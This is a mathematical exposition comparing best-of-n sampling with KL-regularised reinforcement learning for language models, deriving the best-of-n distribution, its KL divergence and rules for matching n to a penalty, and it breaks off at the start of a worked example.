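# Best-of-n sampling as an approximation to the KL-optimal policy

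## Two ways to steer a language model by a reward

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a scoring function gives each response a number, and the user receives the response with the highest number. KL-regularised reinforcement learning (RL) instead adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Best-of-n is easier to set up than RL training, so it is a useful substitute if the two methods give similar results. Checking whether they do requires treating each method as a probability distribution over responses.

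### The base policy and the reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over complete responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it this way. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the entire response. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the model before any steering, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$. The notation omits the prompt because everything below considers one prompt at a time.

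The reward $r(y)$ is a number assigned to each response $y$. It usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and the network learned to score summaries so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. If one summary scores $d$ points above another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, or about 73% for a one-point lead. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also leaves both methods unchanged.

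The problem with maximising expected reward alone is that the resulting policy puts all of its probability on the single top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it happens even when the reward is flawless. In experiments, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation a user may care only about the best output, though even there a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty.

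The other reason to stay close is that reward models make mistakes, especially on text unlike their training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model at a range of penalty strengths and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

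### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the base policy is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the base policy gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A steered policy that gives them 0.5 each has a divergence of

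$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}\approx 0.458-0.235=0.223 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy that always answers A has a divergence of $\log 5\approx 1.61$ nats, and a policy identical to the base has zero. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence, from 0.223 to 0.193 in the 50–50 case. If $\pi$ gives any probability to a response that the base policy never produces, the divergence is infinite, so steering of this kind can only reweight responses the base model could already produce.

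### Two objectives with one solution

There are two standard ways to trade reward against distance. The penalised objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the expected reward,

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta>0$ is the penalty coefficient. A small $\beta$ makes distance cheap and so means strong optimisation. The budgeted objective, which Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point, maximises the expected reward among all policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the KL budget.

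The penalised problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the tilted policy: the base model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Now put both terms of $J_\beta$ under one sum and substitute $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}=Z\,\pi_\beta(y)$:

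$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments coincide, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique maximiser. By the same identity, a policy whose divergence from $\pi_\beta$ is $g$ nats falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly $\beta g$. This is one reason to judge a substitute for the tilted policy by that divergence.

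The same policy solves the budgeted problem. If the budget is $\Delta=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_0)$, any other policy within it has a penalised objective no higher than that of $\pi_\beta$ and a penalty no larger, so its expected reward cannot be higher. Each $\beta$ therefore corresponds to a budget, and a smaller $\beta$ gives a larger one. This correspondence holds up to the budget needed to put all the probability on the top-scoring responses, and any budget beyond that is unused.

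In the two-response example, let A have reward 1 and B reward 0. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.72$ that factor is about 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds, so the 50–50 policy is optimal at this penalty. Its objective is $0.5-0.72\times0.223\approx0.34$. The base policy scores 0.2, and always answering A scores $-0.16$ because the KL penalty is larger than the reward.

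*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) use the tilt $e^{\beta r}$. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so a large value means strong optimisation.

### Why sampling from the tilted policy is hard

The weight $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ of any one response is easy to compute by running the language model and the reward model and multiplying the two factors. $Z$ is hard to compute because it sums this weight over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. One can estimate $Z$ from samples of the base policy, but the sum may come mostly from responses with very high rewards that the base policy rarely produces. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,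 cite the computation needed to estimate $Z$ as the obstacle to using the formula directly. Their method, DPO, trains on pairs of responses and rearranges the formula so that $Z$ cancels.

Generating token by token has the same problem. Choosing the next token with the right probability requires the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all the ways the response might continue from there, which is the same kind of sum at every step.

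So the usual approach is to train the model towards the tilted policy. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), draws responses from the current model, scores each one by its reward minus $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the average score. Training may not reach the tilted policy. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent it, and a training run can also stop early or converge to a worse policy.

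### Best-of-n, and what each method costs

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws $n$ independent responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the base policy, computes $r(y_1),\dots,r(y_n)$, and returns the response with the highest reward. (Some papers call this rejection sampling, but in statistics that term refers to a different procedure, which accepts or rejects each draw on its own until one is accepted.) As Balasundaram and Rameshwar note, the method needs only samples from the language model, whereas KL-regularised RL requires its probabilities. A user can therefore apply best-of-n to a model whose interface returns only text.

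Best-of-n skips RL training, which Stiennon and colleagues report took about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. Both methods still need the reward model. However, best-of-n must generate and score $n$ candidates for every answer, while a trained model generates once, so a service with heavy traffic may soon use more compute on the extra samples than training would have taken. Best-of-n also makes users wait longer to see an answer. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, observe that all the candidates must be complete before the system can show the user any of them, so it can't display a long answer as the model writes it.

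Best-of-n also struggles to move far from the base policy, because its divergence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $n$. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI blog post from April 2022, reports that RL in OpenAI's summarisation work could typically move about 10 nats from the base policy before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws per answer to go as far.

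### Where the comparison came from

Best-of-n was first used in this literature for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to produce summaries for labelers to compare, with $n$ between 8 and 512, and to see how far they could optimize against a scoring rule before quality dropped. They also noticed that, at the same average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the base model in KL.

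A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tried both methods on a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Compared with the unsteered model's answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the RL-trained model's answers 58% of the time. The two methods were not compared at equal distance from the unsteered model, and *WebGPT* offers several explanations for the gap that don't involve the tilted policy. Sixty-four attempts visit many more websites than one, and the reward model can choose among the attempts once they are finished. RL also depends on hyperparameter tuning, which best-of-n does not need.

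In 2022, Korbak and colleagues gave a new interpretation of the theoretical target, whose formula was already known. They treat the base policy as a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing evidence, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. In the two-response example, the prior odds of A are 1 to 4, the evidence favours A by 4 to 1, and the posterior odds are even. On this reading, KL-regularised RL is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on black-box agents, builds on this result and repeats the proof.

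The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target from approximating it. Training is one way to approximate a posterior and drawing samples is another, so we can ask how well a sampling method approximates a target that people had associated with training. Korbak and colleagues discuss filtering and other methods applied at generation time, but they do not work out how well best-of-n approximates the target.

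Later experiments plotted reward against KL for both methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. This result is weaker evidence about the tilted policy than it looks, because they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of RL runs, and the tilted policy is not the optimum without a penalty. They also warn against using KL to compare different methods, since a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward. Mudgal and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for PPO and DPO, and they too describe best-of-n as often giving the better trade-off between reward and KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists PPO as using much more KL than best-of-n.

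These plots use the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ for the divergence of best-of-n. The early papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is an upper bound. The correction favours best-of-n, because its true divergence is never greater than the plots show.

Best-of-n can beat policies that were trained for this trade-off, but it cannot beat the tilted policy, which by construction has the highest expected reward of any policy at its distance from the base. As Yang and colleagues observe, the comparison is with what training achieves in practice, and a win for best-of-n means that the trained policies fell short of the tilted policy they were meant to reach. It does not show how close best-of-n comes to the tilted policy.

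In the two-response example, best-of-3 returns A unless all three draws are B, so it answers A with probability $1-0.8^3=0.488$, as does the tilted policy with $\beta\approx0.75$. This match does not settle whether the two methods agree in general either, because with only two responses, any policy that favours A more than the base does is a tilted policy for some $\beta$. If we add a third response, C, with a reward between the other two, then raising C's reward from 0.1 to 0.9 increases its probability under the tilted policy but leaves best-of-n unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. The two methods therefore cannot agree for every reward. For which rewards, base policies and values of n are they close enough that one can be used in place of the other?

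## Writing down the distribution that best-of-n samples from

The tilted policy has an explicit formula, so comparing best-of-n with it requires a formula for best-of-n too. Apart from the base policy, the only ingredient is the reward quantile,

$$F(y)=P_{z\sim\pi_0}\big[r(z)\le r(y)\big],$$

the fraction of base-policy responses to the same prompt whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. A response with $F(y)=0.9$ scores at least as high as 90% of what the base model writes for this prompt.

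### Rewards without ties

Suppose first that rewards vary continuously, so that two draws never have the same reward. The first draw is $y$ and wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability $\pi_0(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws may be the winner, and two of them cannot both win, so the $n$ equal probabilities add up:

$$\pi_n(y)=n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y).$$

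(Strictly, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_n$ are probability densities here, because with continuous rewards no single response has positive probability.)

Quantiles give the same result. The quantile of a base-policy response is uniform between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the responses fall in the bottom tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. The winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all $n$ quantiles are, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density $n\,u^{n-1}$, which is the Beta$(n,1)$ distribution. Its mean is $n/(n+1)$, so the winner of best-of-4 is on average at the 80th percentile. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses this argument to write the expected reward of best-of-n as $\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$, where $Q(u)$ is the reward at quantile $u$. One pool of scored responses is therefore enough to estimate the average result for every $n$ up to the size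 of the pool, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out.

Another consequence is that best-of-m applied to the outputs of best-of-n is the same as best-of-mn, because $(u^n)^m=u^{mn}$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make a model imitate best-of-n for large $n$, by repeatedly training it to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a recent copy of itself.

### The exact form for real responses

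Real responses are strings of tokens, and each string has a positive probability, so the same one may appear several times among the $n$ draws, for example when a prompt has one obvious short answer. The sum over possible winners then counts some outcomes more than once.

Let $F^-(y)$ be the fraction of base-policy responses that score strictly lower than $y$. All $n$ draws score at most $r(y)$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all score strictly less with probability $F^-(y)^n$. The difference is the probability that the best reward is exactly $r(y)$. If no two different responses share a reward, this is the probability that best-of-n returns $y$:

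$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove this for any finite set of responses. Without ties $F(y)-F^-(y)=\pi_0(y)$, so the difference of powers factors into

$$\pi_n(y)=\pi_0(y)\sum_{i=1}^{n}F^-(y)^{\,i-1}\,F(y)^{\,n-i}.$$

Sessa and colleagues derive this version directly. The $i$-th term times $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is selected and first appears as draw $i$. The earlier draws must score strictly lower than $y$, while the later ones may score lower or be $y$ again. Every term of the sum lies between $F^-(y)^{n-1}$ and $F(y)^{n-1}$. If $y$ is rare enough, these bounds are nearly equal, and the continuous formula is accurate.

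If a prompt has three possible responses, one poor, one fair and one good, and the base policy gives them probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, then best-of-4 has the following distribution.

| Response | Base probability | $F$ | $F^4$ | Best-of-4 probability | Ratio to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3164 | 0.3164 | 0.42 |
| Fair | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.8145 | 0.4981 | 2.49 |
| Good | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.1855 | 3.71 |

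Best-of-4 returns the poor response only if all four draws produce it. It returns the good response whenever at least one draw produces it, but that happens less than a fifth of the time, so it returns the fair response most often. The continuous formula would fail here, giving "probabilities" of 1.27, 0.69 and 0.20 for the poor, fair and good responses. Whether the result resembles a tilted policy depends on the sizes of the three rewards, which this calculation doesn't use.

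Different responses can also share a reward, for instance when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. In that case $F^n-(F^-)^n$ is the probability that the winner comes from the group with that reward, and the tie-breaking rule divides this probability within the group. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) and *Whether or Where?* both choose uniformly at random among the top-scoring draws. Those draws are ordinary base-policy samples from the group, so its members keep their base-policy proportions:

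$$\pi_n(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\frac{F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n}{F(y)-F^-(y)}.$$

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks tied responses by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. This is convenient in proofs, but it favours responses later in the order. If a prompt has two equally likely responses with equal rewards, best-of-2 with random tie-breaking leaves their probabilities at 50% each. A fixed order changes them to 75% and 25%, which adds a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the base policy without increasing the reward. The tilted policy keeps the base policy's relative probabilities for responses with equal rewards, so random tie-breaking is better for comparing best-of-n with it.

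### Base policy times an increasing function of reward

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place both policies in one family:

$$\pi(y)\propto f(r(y))\,\pi_0(y),$$

where $f$ is a function that never decreases as the reward rises, and may differ from prompt to prompt. For the tilted policy $f$ is $e^{r/\beta}$. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, $f$ is the quantile of the reward raised to the power $n-1$.

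Beirami and colleagues study another member of this family, which they call rewind-and-repeat. It keeps sampling until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold, so its $f$ is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. If a fraction $1/n$ of base-policy responses reach the threshold, the procedure needs $n$ draws on average, like best-of-n. But its KL divergence from the base policy is $\log n$, which for large $n$ is nearly one nat more than that of best-of-n.

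Every policy in the family keeps the base policy's relative probabilities among responses with the same reward. Two policies in the family can therefore differ only in how much probability they give to each reward level, so we can compare them using only the scores of samples from the base policy.

Best-of-n and the tilted policy differ in the factor by which each multiplies the base probability. For best-of-n this factor is $n\,F(y)^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$. The same bound holds for discrete responses, because best-of-n can return $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is $y$, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_0(y)$. The tilted policy's factor is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which depends on how large the reward is.

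For example, suppose one response has a base probability of one in a million and a positive reward, while every other response has reward 0. Best-of-100 returns the rare response for about one in 10,000 prompts, whatever its reward. If the reward equals $\beta$, the tilted policy returns it less than three times in a million. If the reward is $20\beta$, the tilted policy returns it 99.8% of the time. So best-of-100 can return a rare response far more or far less often than the tilted policy does. The cap applies both to an excellent answer and to a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

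Best-of-n makes low-scoring responses very unlikely. The lowest-scoring tenth of base-policy responses receives a total probability of $0.1^n$, or one in 10,000 for best-of-4. The tilted policy makes them this unlikely only if their rewards are far enough below the rest.

### The reward for which best-of-n is optimal

Although best-of-n is not in general the tilted policy for the reward it uses, it is exactly the tilted policy for another reward. With continuous rewards, $F^{n-1}=\exp((n-1)\log F)$, so

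$$\pi_n(y)=n\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big((n-1)\log F(y)\big)=n\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log F(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

This is the formula for the tilted policy, with $\log F(y)$ in place of $r(y)$. The normalising constant agrees as well, because the average of $F^{n-1}$ under the base policy is $\int_0^1u^{n-1}\,du=1/n$. Since the tilted policy is the unique maximiser of its objective, best-of-n is the unique maximiser of

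$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)]-\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The identity holds for every $n\ge2$ and for responses of any length. The penalty $\beta$ shrinks as $n$ grows, from 1 for best-of-2 to 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/63 for best-of-64. These values apply to a reward measured in log quantiles, so they cannot be used directly when training a model on the original reward.

The log quantile is an unusual reward. The table lists its value at several quantiles and the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the base probability at each one.

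| Quantile $F$ | $\log F$ | Factor for $n=4$ | Factor for $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.004 | below $10^{-60}$ |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | below $10^{-16}$ |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 3.88 | 34.0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 64 |

Moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 1.61 to $\log F$, but moving from the 99th percentile to the top adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n encourages a policy to avoid bad responses more than to produce outstanding ones. They also conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit flaws in the reward model.

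Their own statement of the identity covers discrete responses exactly. It keeps $\beta=1/(n-1)$ and adds a correction to the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{BOND}}(y)=\log F(y)+\frac{1}{n-1}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right)^{i-1}.$$

The correction accounts for repeated draws of the same response and lies between 0 and $(\log n)/(n-1)$. With continuous rewards it is the same for every response, so it has no effect. It has a large effect in the three-response example, where tilting by $\log F$ alone at $\beta=1/3$ gives probabilities of 0.588, 0.319 and 0.093. With the correction, the rewards become −0.288, 0.304 and 0.437, and tilting by them gives exactly the best-of-4 distribution. The correction matters less for generated text, and Sessa and colleagues drop it in training because they saw no significant effect.

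Amini and colleagues approach the identity from the other side. They train a policy $\pi$ to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_n)$, its divergence from the best-of-n distribution, and prove that

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_n)\;\ge\;(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The right-hand side is the log-quantile objective multiplied by $n-1$. With continuous rewards the two sides differ only by the constant $\log n$, so the same policy maximises both. With discrete rewards the definition of the quantile matters. Amini and colleagues count only strictly lower rewards, which gives the worst response a quantile of zero and a log quantile of minus infinity. A policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore never returns that response, although the best-of-n policy returns it with probability $\pi_0(y)^n$.

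Both groups use these formulas to train a model that produces best-of-n quality from a single draw, which requires estimating $F$. To estimate it for a given response, Sessa and colleagues sample from the base policy on the same prompt and take the fraction of samples that score no higher. They warn that errors in this estimate matter more as $n$ grows, because the formula raises $F$ to the power $n-1$. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) instead uses the same factor to train a model to do well when best-of-n is applied to its outputs, weighting each response in the training update in proportion to $n\,F^{n-1}$. In that paper, $F$ is the probability that a response from the current policy has a strictly lower reward, estimated from a running record of the last 4,000 rewards.

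Gui and colleagues make a similar but approximate claim. They describe best-of-n as essentially equivalent to the RL policy for a transformed reward, but their transformation is $F$, whereas the identity holds exactly for $\log F$. Tilting by $F$ gives the highest possible chance of beating a base-policy response at a given KL divergence, and best-of-n comes within one percentage point of it.

### What remains to be approximated

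The identity makes it clearer what someone is claiming when they say that best-of-n approximates KL-regularised RL. The two policies apply the same kind of tilt to different rewards, so the quality of the approximation depends on how $\log F$ differs from the reward one started with. For a given response, the log ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}=(n-1)\log F(y)-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\log(nZ),$$

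where $\beta$ and $Z$ now belong to the tilted policy for the original reward. The last term is the same for every response. The policies therefore coincide if $r(y)/\beta$ and $(n-1)\log F(y)$ differ only by a constant, and otherwise best-of-n gives too much probability to some responses and too little to others.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar give an example in which the best-of-n and tilted policies coincide. A response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the base policy is uniform. The reward is $b+\beta(n-1)\log y$ for some constant $b$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient (the inverse of their $\beta$). This reward increases with $y$, so $F(y)=y$, and both policies have density $n\,y^{n-1}$. If the reward were $y$, best-of-n would still have this density, which falls to zero as $y$ approaches 0, but the tilted policy's density would be proportional to $e^{y/\beta}$, which stays positive.

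### The KL divergence from the base policy

The density also gives the distance that best-of-n moves from the base policy. The log ratio of $\pi_n$ to $\pi_0$ is $\log n+(n-1)\log F(y)$, and the average of $\log F$ under best-of-n is $\int_0^1\log u\cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du=-1/n$. With continuous rewards, therefore,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This distance is 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$, 3.17 for $n=64$ and 5.91 for $n=1000$. Once $n$ is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. The formula contains neither the prompt nor the reward model, so one can calculate the distance before drawing any samples.

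For discrete responses, the formula is an upper bound because each response covers an interval of quantiles, and merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh (2024) proves the bound from this principle, the data-processing inequality, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. The proof also covers responses with tied rewards, provided that best-of-n and the base policy choose among them with the same relative probabilities, as they do under random tie-breaking.

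The bound can be loose. In the three-response example, the true divergence of best-of-4 is 0.425 nats, but the formula gives 0.636. With two equally likely responses, the true value never exceeds $\log2\approx0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $n=64$, that is a negligible 0.008 nats. Open-ended prompts with long answers often meet such a condition, but prompts with short factual answers do not. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at $n\approx20$.

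For such prompts they propose an estimate based on $\varepsilon$, the base probability of the response that best-of-n returned. Let $q=1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ be the probability that $n$ draws include that response at least once. The estimate is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\left[\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right].$$

The estimate never exceeds $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, on average, it is still an upper bound on the true divergence, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. In the three-response example, the estimate averages 0.515 nats, which removes a little over half of the formula's error. Computing it requires the model's probabilities as well as its samples.

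## Choosing n to match a KL penalty, and measuring the remaining gap

Best-of-n is controlled by $n$, and the tilted policy by $\beta$. To replace one method with the other, a user needs a rule for matching $n$ to $\beta$ and a way to measure how much the matched policies still differ. The log-quantile identity gives the match $\beta=1/(n-1)$, but only for the reward $\log F$. For any other reward, the right match depends on the distribution of rewards under the base policy.

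### Three matching rules

Two of the rules start from $\Delta=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base policy. We already know $\Delta$ if we start from a fixed KL budget, but we have to estimate it if we start from $\beta$, because the same $\beta$ can move the policy far under one reward and hardly at all under another.

The simplest rule, used by both Yang and colleagues and Mroueh, sets $n=e^{\Delta}$, rounded to a whole number. The divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the rule stays within the budget $\Delta$ but leaves at least $(n-1)/n$ nats of it unused, which is nearly a whole nat for large $n$. When the budget is small, this is a large share of it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the rule with ten-token responses and a budget of 1.1 nats, for which $e^\Delta\approx3$. Best-of-3 has a divergence of at most 0.43 nats, well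 under half the budget.

The second rule chooses $n$ to make the two divergences equal. For long responses this means solving $\log n-(n-1)/n=\Delta$, which again requires only $\Delta$. In the example with 1.1 nats, the answer is about 7 draws instead of 3. For large $n$ the solution is close to $e^{\Delta+1}$, so this rule uses about 2.7 times as many draws as the first. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula overstates the divergence of best-of-n for prompts with short answers, so matching the divergences on those prompts takes more draws than the formula gives.

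Balasundaram and Rameshwar use both rules in one paper. For a response of $m$ tokens with a budget of $\delta$ nats per token, they set $n=e^{m\delta}$, and for outputs of length one they equate the divergences. This makes sense because their result for long responses concerns the gap divided by $m$. One unused nat hardly matters when spread over thousands of tokens, but it does matter for a single prompt with a budget of two or three nats.

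The third rule makes the expected rewards equal. It requires the most information because both averages depend on the whole distribution of rewards for the prompt. The tilted policy has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base, so best-of-n needs at least as much divergence to match its expected reward. Apart from rounding, $n=e^\Delta$ therefore always gives the fewest draws, equal divergence gives more, and equal reward gives at least as many as equal divergence.

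All of this applies to one prompt. With a fixed $\beta$, $\Delta$ varies between prompts, while best-of-n moves about the same distance on every prompt that has long answers. A single $n$ can therefore match the tilted policy only on average, and matching it on each prompt requires choosing $n$ separately for each one.

### The gap identity

The KL gap is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, the divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the tilted policy. To find it, take the log ratio of the two policies and substitute the formula for $\pi_\beta$:

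$$\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}=\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\log Z.$$

Averaging under best-of-n gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]}{\beta}+\log Z.$$

The same calculation with $\pi_\beta$ in place of $\pi_n$ has zero on the left, since a policy has no divergence from itself. Subtracting it removes $\log Z$:

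$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]}{\beta}.$$

The derivation doesn't rely on any property specific to best-of-n, so the identity holds for any policy with a finite KL divergence from the base, including one produced by training. It also holds when averaged over prompts, because averaging is linear.

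Under the equal-divergence rule, the first two terms cancel, and the gap is the reward shortfall divided by $\beta$. Under the equal-reward rule, the last term is zero, and the gap is the extra divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy, compared with the optimal policy. Under $n=e^\Delta$, neither simplification applies, and the gap is the reward shortfall divided by $\beta$, minus the amount by which best-of-n's divergence from the reference policy falls below $\Delta$.

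Lemma 2 of Yang and colleagues follows directly. Suppose a policy's divergence from the base is within the budget $\Delta$, and its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the tilted policy's. The first two terms then sum to at most zero, so the gap is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. Any method that earns nearly as much reward as the tilted policy on the same budget must therefore also be close to it as a distribution. This gives a theoretical reason to expect best-of-n to resemble the tilted policy whenever its reward is close to optimal. The bound weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. For a reward shortfall of 0.01, it is 0.01 nats at $\beta=1$ and 1 nat at $\beta=0.01$.

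Multiplying the identity by $\beta$ and rearranging it gives the earlier result that best-of-n falls short of the best penalised objective by exactly $\beta$ times the gap. Dandapanthula and colleagues and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also prove this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers from it that ranking policies by the penalised objective is the same as ranking them by their divergence to the tilted policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form of the optimum to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

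The ranking result leads to a better way of choosing $n$ for a given $\beta$. The $n$ with the smallest gap is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

and this expression contains neither $Z$ nor $\Delta$. A user can compute it without knowing anything about the tilted policy.

The reverse problem, finding the $\beta$ that a given $n$ approximates best, has a different answer. In the formula with $\log Z$, the slope of the gap with respect to $1/\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]$. This slope increases with $1/\beta$, so the gap is smallest where the slope is zero, which is where the two policies have equal expected reward. The equal-reward rule therefore gives the closest tilted policy for a fixed $n$.

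### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has five equally likely responses with rewards 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.8, and let $\beta=0.5$. The tilted policy gives them probabilities of 0.019, 0.042, 0.077, 0.171 and 0.692. Best-of-n selects the response with the $i$-th lowest reward with probability $(i/5)^n-((i-1)/5)^n$.

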